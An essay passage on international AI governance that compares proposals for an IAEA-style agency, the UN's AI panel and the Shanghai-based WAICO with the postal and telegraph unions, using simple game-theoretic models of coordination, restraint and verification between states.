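The main alternative to the narrow approach takes the IAEA as its model. Its supporters argue that if some AI systems could do catastrophic harm, a government that restrains its own developers needs to know that other governments are restraining theirs, and it cannot learn this from published standards. The IAEA sends inspectors to nuclear sites, and governments created it in 1957, at a tense stage of the Cold War, so rivalry between governments does not rule out such a body.

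Supporters differ on how much power the proposed body should have. The summaries of the first three proposals below come from Maas and Villalobos. Jianyun Huang, a legal scholar at Sun Yat-sen University, set out the fourth in *Should AI Be Organized?* (Völkerrechtsblog, 2026). The last comes from Chesterman and Hall's *We can't wait for an AI crisis before taking action* (2026).

| Proposal | Main work | Means of securing compliance |
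|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman of OpenAI and others | Test the most powerful systems against safety standards | Inspections, audits and limits on deployment |
| Lewis Ho and others | Set standards for advanced AI and help states apply them | Self-reporting, monitoring within countries, or inspection of large data centres |
| Robert Trager and others | Certify that countries oversee AI properly | Trade barriers against countries without a certificate |
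| Huang | Set binding safety standards and share technology with poorer countries | Treaty obligations, monitoring and dispute settlement |
| Chesterman and Hall | Gather evidence, support common standards for tests and incident reports, and help national regulators | No inspections or penalties described |

Trager's design is less intrusive than it looks, because each state would regulate its own companies and the international body would judge the state. This reduces the risk that foreign inspectors take trade secrets. The trade barriers would give the body more leverage over its members than the postal union has ever had.

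Huang borrows from technical bodies as well as from the IAEA. He admires the International Civil Aviation Organization's rule that a state must notify the organisation when it departs from a common standard. Other members can then see which states have departed, and in his account this visibility has produced wide compliance without sanctions. He adds that ITU recommendations often gain force when governments write them into national law. But he thinks such bodies "can recommend but cannot compel", so he would place their expert committees inside a binding treaty. States would sign a general convention first and add stricter protocols as they came to agree.

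Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, and Wendy Hall, a computer scientist at Southampton, both served on the UN's advisory body on AI. They propose an International Artificial Intelligence Agency. Its name echoes the IAEA, but most of its work would suit the ITU. It would not "license every model", though that wording leaves open whether it might license some. Maas and Villalobos describe Chesterman's earlier proposal for an agency of the same name, which included graduated enforcement and forensic work to trace whoever was responsible for a "rogue" AI. The 2026 version is much closer to the narrow approach, but it would still create a new agency, with a wider remit than Nabil would accept.

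Chesterman and Hall would start with a coalition of willing states and not let the United States or China hold up the process. The founders of the postal union likewise did not let France hold them up in 1874. The other members could still exchange letters without France. An AI agency that lacked the two leading AI powers could publish test methods, but it would have little power over the companies whose models it most wanted to test.

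Several critics doubt that inspection could work at all. The review reports that some argue inspectors cannot safeguard AI systems the way they safeguard nuclear material, and others that governments would never agree to such close oversight. The IAEA itself opened in 1957, adopted its first safeguards document in 1961, took on a leading role in preventing the spread of nuclear weapons with the treaty of 1968, and gained stronger verification powers only in 1997. So even the standard example of an ambitious agency began with much less power than it has now, as advocates of a modest start would recommend. But gaining those powers took forty years, which people who expect dangerous AI systems soon have good reason to find alarming. Röhrlich adds that states adopted only the nuclear controls they were willing to accept, rather than the most foolproof ones.

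### The bodies that exist

Governments have so far chosen bodies with little power. In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created two. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has forty experts who write an annual report that must not prescribe policy. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is a forum for governments and others. It held its first session in Geneva in July 2026, where the panel was due to present its preliminary report. Both bodies are close to what Nabil recommended. Unlike the Universal Postal Union, they together cover almost every civilian use of AI rather than a narrow subject, and they don't write technical rules that members must follow.

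That same month Altman proposed a "simple framework" for advanced AI, which Chesterman and Hall describe as a US-led forum of governments, independent experts and others. They thought it better than nothing but objected that it left out the UN.

The UPU has kept to postal matters. It has proposed a voluntary framework that would guide postal operators in their use of AI and leave wider AI regulation to others.

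On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries signed a treaty in Shanghai to establish the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation, based in Shanghai, meant to promote cooperation on AI and its global governance and to keep the technology's development "beneficial, safe and fair".

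Those aims are broad, but WAICO's powers appear limited. Xinhua's *世界人工智能合作组织未来将重点开展三方面工作* (2026), a report in Chinese from the state news agency, describes WAICO as a platform for exchange and cooperation. According to the report, membership will not place "unnecessary" limits on a country's AI development or affect its dealings with others. The first of three priorities is to help developing countries through training, joint research and better access to AI. WAICO will also match countries that have AI resources with countries that need them, and support the UN's work on AI. Neither the ministry nor Xinhua mentions binding safety standards, licensing or inspection.

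Going by this description, WAICO differs greatly from the design Huang published under the same name eight days after the ceremony. Its announced priorities have more in common with development aid and trade promotion, and they include no common technical rule, so it is not a postal union for AI either.

Its membership also makes it a poor test of whether rivals can agree. Stan (2026), in *World AI Cooperation Organization founded in Shanghai*, relays a Reuters report that lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela among the founders, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. The United States did not sign. At the launch, Xi Jinping called the organisation a major Chinese move to answer the call of the Global South (Xinhua, *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization*, 2026). Röhrlich observed of the IAEA that governments build such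 bodies partly to claim leadership in a field, which seems true of the Shanghai organisation too.

Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam have since joined, signing on 31 July, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). On 6 November, China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)). Three days later, a foreign ministry spokesman said that there were 38 founding members and that China was the first to ratify (Cao and Sun (2026), *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*). The organisation was still being set up.

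## Does the comparison hold for AI?

The postal treaty set no penalty for breaking its rules, and most of the rules did not need one. A postal service that ignored the common weight limits would mainly have delayed its own customers' letters. AI rules can work without penalties only where a government gains nothing by breaking them.

Arthur Stein distinguished coordination problems from collaboration problems in a 1982 article that became a chapter of *Why Nations Cooperate*. In a coordination problem, everyone gains from following the same rule, and no one gains by leaving it once they have agreed on it. In a collaboration problem, everyone gains from mutual restraint, but each gains more by cheating. The standard model of a collaboration problem is the prisoners' dilemma. Snidal (1985), in *Coordination versus Prisoners' Dilemma*, complained that scholars had come to treat it as the only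 problem of cooperation.

### A shared form and a race

Suppose countries A and B must each choose a format for reporting AI accidents. The numbers are illustrative, with A's payoff first.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Once both countries use format 1, switching alone lowers a country's payoff from 2 to 0. Their only difficulty is settling on the same format, which a treaty can solve by naming one. A bureau can then publish the current version and circulate proposed changes. Stein thinks such problems don't strictly require even this much, since a convention like driving on the right can solve them.

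Now suppose each country must decide whether to hold back from building a dangerous AI system.

| | B holds back | B presses on |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A presses on | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A gets one more point by pressing on, and the same is true for B. They end up with 2 each, although both would prefer 3. A treaty that only declares restraint to be the rule does not change these payoffs.

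Inspectors and penalties can change the payoffs. If inspectors catch a cheat with probability *p*, and a cheat they catch loses *F* points, cheating gains 1 − *pF* points on average. Restraint is the better choice only when *pF* is greater than 1, so a penalty of 2 points works only if inspectors catch more than half of all cheats. Without inspectors, *p* is zero, so no penalty is large enough to deter cheating.

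No world court can impose *F* on a great power, so the penalty is usually retaliation by the other side. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, works out how quickly the other side must notice. In his model, both countries go back to racing for good once either catches the other cheating. In the terms of the table, restraint then holds if

*r* × *d* ≤ ln[(*T* − *P*) / (*T* − *R*)]

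*r* is the yearly rate at which governments discount the future, and *d* is the number of years cheating goes unnoticed. *T* is the yearly payoff from cheating, *R* from mutual restraint and *P* from mutual racing. With the table's values of 4, 3 and 2, the right-hand side is ln 2, or about 0.69. At a discount rate of 10 percent, restraint survives even if cheating goes unnoticed for almost seven years. If a secret lead is worth 10 a year instead of 4, the limit falls to sixteen months. If the lead is decisive, retaliation comes too late and the model no longer applies. This case most worries people who fear advanced AI.

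Both tables assume that governments care about their own payoffs. Stein points out that a government which cares only about its lead over a rival has no common interest with that rival. The gap between them stays at zero whether both show restraint, both race, or both adopt a shared form. American and Chinese leaders probably care about both their own payoffs and their lead, which makes even easy agreements between them harder than the first table suggests.

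### Whose standard wins

Two formats are seldom equally good for everyone. If country A gets 3 points and country B gets 1 when both use format 1, and the reverse when both use format 2, each country has a reason to hold out for the format it prefers. Both would still do better with either format than with a mismatch.

In *Global Communications and National Power*, Stephen Krasner argues that disputes over which solution to adopt have shaped international communications more than cheating has. Governments agreed on what they wanted to avoid, and bargaining power largely decided which solution they chose. Dividing up the radio spectrum caused little conflict before the 1970s, but conflict grew when new technologies gave states new interests and leverage. In radio broadcasting and remote sensing (observing other countries from space), power was very unequal and governments disagreed on basic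 principles. They agreed on no common regime, and the stronger states did as they pleased.

The dispute over terminal dues was about gains of this kind. Stein describes countries defecting from a coordination agreement openly, and at some loss to themselves, to force the others onto a different rule. The American notice of withdrawal also fits that description.

Fearon objects to sorting problems into two types. He argues that nearly every agreement begins with bargaining over terms and then needs enforcing, with a few exceptions such as air traffic guidelines. The postal treaty fits this pattern, since its members first bargained over transit rates and then had to rely on one another's accounts. But the sending and transit posts handled the same bags, so each could check the other's figures during its ordinary work. Governments can't check one another's AI training runs this way, because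 no foreign government handles another country's runs.

In his model, the longer governments expect an agreement to last, the easier it is to enforce, but the harder they bargain beforehand, because the loser will have to live with bad terms for longer. Halving the rate at which governments discount future payoffs doubles the expected length of a stand-off. The founders of the two unions may have eased their own bargaining by adopting the Morse apparatus provisionally and giving the postal treaty an initial term of three years.

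Engineers also quarrel over who gains from a standard. Simcoe's *Standard Setting Committees* links such conflicts, which arose as the internet became commercial, to a slowdown between 1993 and 2003 in the output of the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards. AI is already commercial, so its standards bodies won't have the early years of little commercial conflict that the internet's engineers had.

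### Sorting the AI tasks

Most of the rules sought by advocates of a modest body look like coordination at first sight. In the table below, provenance marks are labels that record where an image or text came from, and AI agents are programs that carry out tasks on their own.

| Task | Gain from a common rule | Where breaking it could pay |
|---|---|---|
| Protocols for AI agents | Agents from different makers can work together | Rarely, though a dominant company may push its own design |
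| Incident-report formats | Regulators can compare and pool reports | Leaving out embarrassing incidents |
| Evaluation terms | A test result means the same thing everywhere | Stretching a definition to flatter one's own system |
| Content-provenance marks | Software can read a mark made abroad | Leaving the mark off propaganda or fraud |
| Limits on dangerous capabilities | Everyone is safer if all hold back | Building the system in secret |

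Agent protocols are closest to the postal case, because an agent that follows a private protocol cuts itself off from other systems. They are also the area where governments can add the least. In 2024, Anthropic published its Model Context Protocol for connecting AI systems to outside tools and data. Its rivals OpenAI and Google adopted it the next year without a treaty.

Agreeing on a form for incident reports is a coordination problem. Getting governments to fill it in honestly is a different kind of problem, because a government that reports a near-disaster may embarrass its own companies and give rivals useful information. A bureau without inspectors could expect properly completed forms, but only for the incidents that governments were willing to disclose.

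The comparison is more disputable for provenance marks. A common format would help honest publishers, who want software everywhere to read their marks. But people who want to deceive gain by leaving the mark off, so the format alone would do little about the fakes that prompted the demand for it.

Agreement on evaluation terms may have to wait for better science. Stein recalls that national quarantine rules varied enormously in the mid-nineteenth century, when nobody agreed on how diseases spread and governments used the rules against commercial rivals. Discoveries about cholera, plague and yellow fever then gave governments a basis for agreement. Governments can already define "dangerous capability", but a shared definition is of limited use until testers agree on how to measure one. Tests are also harder to share than definitions. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical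 Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) warns that evaluating a model's knowledge of chemical, biological or nuclear weapons can expose national secrets.

Limits on dangerous capabilities are the clearest collaboration problem, though even this depends on whether the system would endanger its own builder, which is disputed. If it would, pressing on alone might be worth 2 instead of 4. Each country would then prefer to hold back as long as the other did, and reassurance would matter more than punishment. Stein calls this an assurance game. Verification would still be useful because each government would want to see what the other was doing.

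A task can also change category. Under the old radio rules, as Stein describes them, countries claimed free frequencies and registered them with an international board. As the band filled up, some latecomers decided that a jammed signal was better than none. They no longer shared the others' interest in avoiding interference and began to call for planned allocation instead of first come, first served.

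### Private companies

The governments that signed at Bern ran their own postal services, so they could largely carry out what they had agreed, but private companies build the most advanced AI systems. The telegraph offers better evidence here because private companies ran telegraph services from early on.

According to Müller's *Beyond the Means of 99 Percent of the Population*, the Telegraph Union required its members to own or fully control their landlines. Britain was absent in 1865 for that reason, but could join after it bought out its inland telegraph companies under an 1868 bill. The United States kept its telegraphs private and stayed out until 1932.

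Undersea cables remained mostly private everywhere. In 1898 companies provided almost 90 percent of the long-distance lines, and four of them dominated the market. From 1871 the telegraph union let cable companies speak but not vote at its conferences, and it had no authority over their prices. At the London conference of 1879, thirty of the sixty-eight delegates came from the companies.

The cable companies made good use of their seats. Two years before the conference, Patey, a senior British Post Office official due to preside over it, told the companies that he would propose a radical cut in rates, including on routes outside Europe. James Anderson of the Eastern group replied that governments would lose £579,382 a year, and reminded him that the cables had thirty thousand shareholders. Patey dropped the plan before any vote and offered to support an increase on the companies' main routes.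 The transatlantic rate fell to a shilling a word in 1888 and stayed there until after the First World War.

The union had more success with definitions. Customers were saving money by running several words together. This dispute was also partly about money, but both customers and companies needed a ruling on what counted as a word. Rules agreed at St Petersburg in 1875 allowed fifteen characters per word within Europe and ten beyond it, so "responsibility" counted as one word in a telegram to Paris and two in a telegram to New York.

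An AI body without authority over companies could probably repeat that success with terms and formats. The cable rates are a reason not to expect it to restrain anything profitable. Governments could have regulated the cable companies through national law, as they can AI companies now. Müller leaves open whether governments chose not to or gave in to lobbying.

The comparison can still be useful despite these differences. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. It found that an analogy can be useful where it fails, because it can show that a successful policy would not transfer. The postal practice of letting operators write their own rules is a good candidate for a policy that would not transfer, because in AI it would put companies in charge of the limits on their own products.

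### Four years between congresses

The delegates at Bern agreed on a treaty in less than four weeks, but this was eleven years after the first postal conference in Paris. Telegraph conferences met roughly every five years, and regular postal congresses now meet every four. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, between the regular congresses of 2021 and 2025. An AI body on the postal timetable would have held its first regular congress after the release almost three years later.

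Negotiations tend to take longer when more countries take part. Cihon, Maas and Kemp (2020), in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, compare two rounds of trade talks. In 1947, 19 countries took eight months to agree on a 26 percent cut in tariffs. The round that began in 1986 had 125 parties and took 91 months to agree on a 38 percent cut. With AI, a few states also have much more at stake than the rest, and companies know much more than governments. Cihon, Maas and Kemp say that either condition makes a new technology especially hard to govern centrally.

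Slowness matters less for some rules than for others. The 15-gram letter of 1863 still suited the delegates of 1874, and a form for recording when and where an accident happened could last as long. A list of dangerous capabilities or a computing-power threshold might be out of date before governments ratified it. Experts could revise such details between congresses, but only if members gave up the kind of veto that each telegraph service held over changes to the 1865 regulations.

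Governments also change their minds while they negotiate. Anton Leicht's *The Early Death of International AI Governance* gives the EU's AI Act as an example. The act began as technical legislation on a marginal subject. When AI became politically important, ministers and heads of government took over from the specialists, reopened earlier compromises and almost caused it to fail. The same could happen to a narrow body on incident reports after the first serious incident.

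### What governments want

Leicht mainly argues that better institutional design cannot make international AI governance work, because the obstacle is national interest. The United States can address most of its concerns through domestic regulation and wants little from other countries on AI. It would distrust any process that China led, and middle powers that depend on American chips and models would be wary of joining one. These countries also have too little leverage to force the United States and China into an agreement. Verification makes agreement harder still, since it could require disclosing model weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) or confidential training methods.

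His historical example is the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922. Good arguments against the naval arms race had been available for years, but it paused only when Britain could no longer afford to compete and the United States had less need of a large fleet.

One reply is that a narrow body needs very little of this. *The Micro-politics of International Commissions* describes how the telegraph delegates avoided taking sides between Prussia and Austria by keeping to cables, tariffs and procedures. Both states signed the telegraph convention in 1865 and were at war with each other the following year. A common reporting format likewise requires no government to open its laboratories or give up its lead. Leicht himself observes that past agreements on civilian technology succeeded by avoiding access to security-sensitive information.

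That answers Leicht's point about verification better than his point about the United States, because asking little of a government does not give it a reason to join. Members of the postal union got their letters delivered across the world, whereas the main American gain from a shared AI form would be less paperwork for companies that operate abroad. Leicht doubts that even this would interest Washington, which in his view has no AI rules of its own to export and prefers to threaten foreign regulators directly. The UN's two AI bodies and the Shanghai organisation are weak evidence against his view, since none of them requires the United States to do anything.

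Leicht expects international agreements on AI to be "narrow, transactional, and reactive", but his model is the 2015 deal on Iran's nuclear programme, not a modest international body. That deal addressed one danger from one country and relied on intrusive inspections. He expects leaders to make such deals in a crisis and wants experts to prepare short, separable proposals in advance. A standing bureau could keep those proposals up to date, but so could a university.

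A more promising job for a modest body is research on verification. Bucknall and colleagues looked for areas of AI safety in which rivals could work together without advancing dangerous capabilities, leaking secrets or giving each other opportunities for sabotage. They identified verification methods and shared protocols as possible candidates, citing the Joint Verification Experiment, in which American and Soviet scientists worked on ways to check nuclear agreements during the Cold War. They assessed the risks of cooperation but did not ask whether the rival governments currently want to take part. Still, this research needs little trust at the start and would make a stricter agreement easier to enforce later.

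### Can a modest body grow?

Some people who want a stronger agency might accept a weak one, hoping it will develop. The ITU's remit has grown from telegrams to include telephone networks, radio spectrum and satellite orbits.

Müller recounts that the Telegraph Union was slow to take on the telephone and radio, and followed private companies in seeing them as threats to established markets. Governments created a separate radio union in 1906 and did not merge it with the Telegraph Union until 1932. The union's power over its members grew more slowly than the list of subjects it covered. Countries had to register their radio frequencies, but Stein notes that nobody challenged the Soviet Union when it broadcast on other countries' unused frequencies.

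Governments fought harder over the International Telecommunication Union (ITU) as its subjects became more important. At a conference in Dubai in 2012, members split over a revised telecommunications treaty, partly because some feared that it would extend government control to the internet. Eighty-nine countries signed and 55 did not, including the United States and Britain. In 2022 an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, beat a Russian, Rashid Ismailov, by 139 votes to 25 to become secretary-general, after a campaign that many observers treated as a contest over the internet's future. The ITU kept allocating spectrum throughout, so politics need not ruin the technical work. But a larger mandate gives rival governments more to fight over, and an AI body would attract their attention sooner than the ITU did when it handled only telegraphy.

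The IAEA is the better example of a body whose powers grew, but its founding statute already provided for inspections, so its members were strengthening something they had agreed to in principle. If a body's founders had deliberately left inspections out, its members would first have to agree to the principle.

Cihon and colleagues warn that a weak start could do harm. A central institution that survives without being effective may block better ones, and a public failure could discredit later proposals. Their warning is about centralised bodies, which handle many issues, so it applies less to an organisation that only maintains a reporting format. It applies more if governments cite that organisation as proof that they have dealt with AI. Relying on many small bodies also disadvantages poorer countries, which cannot afford to send experts to all of them.

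They do not think brittleness is inevitable, and suggest renegotiating periodically, including clauses that end an arrangement unless members renew it, and expanding in modules. For instance, a treaty on reporting formats could let willing members add an inspection protocol later without reopening the original text. The United States and China could both join the treaty without joining the protocol.
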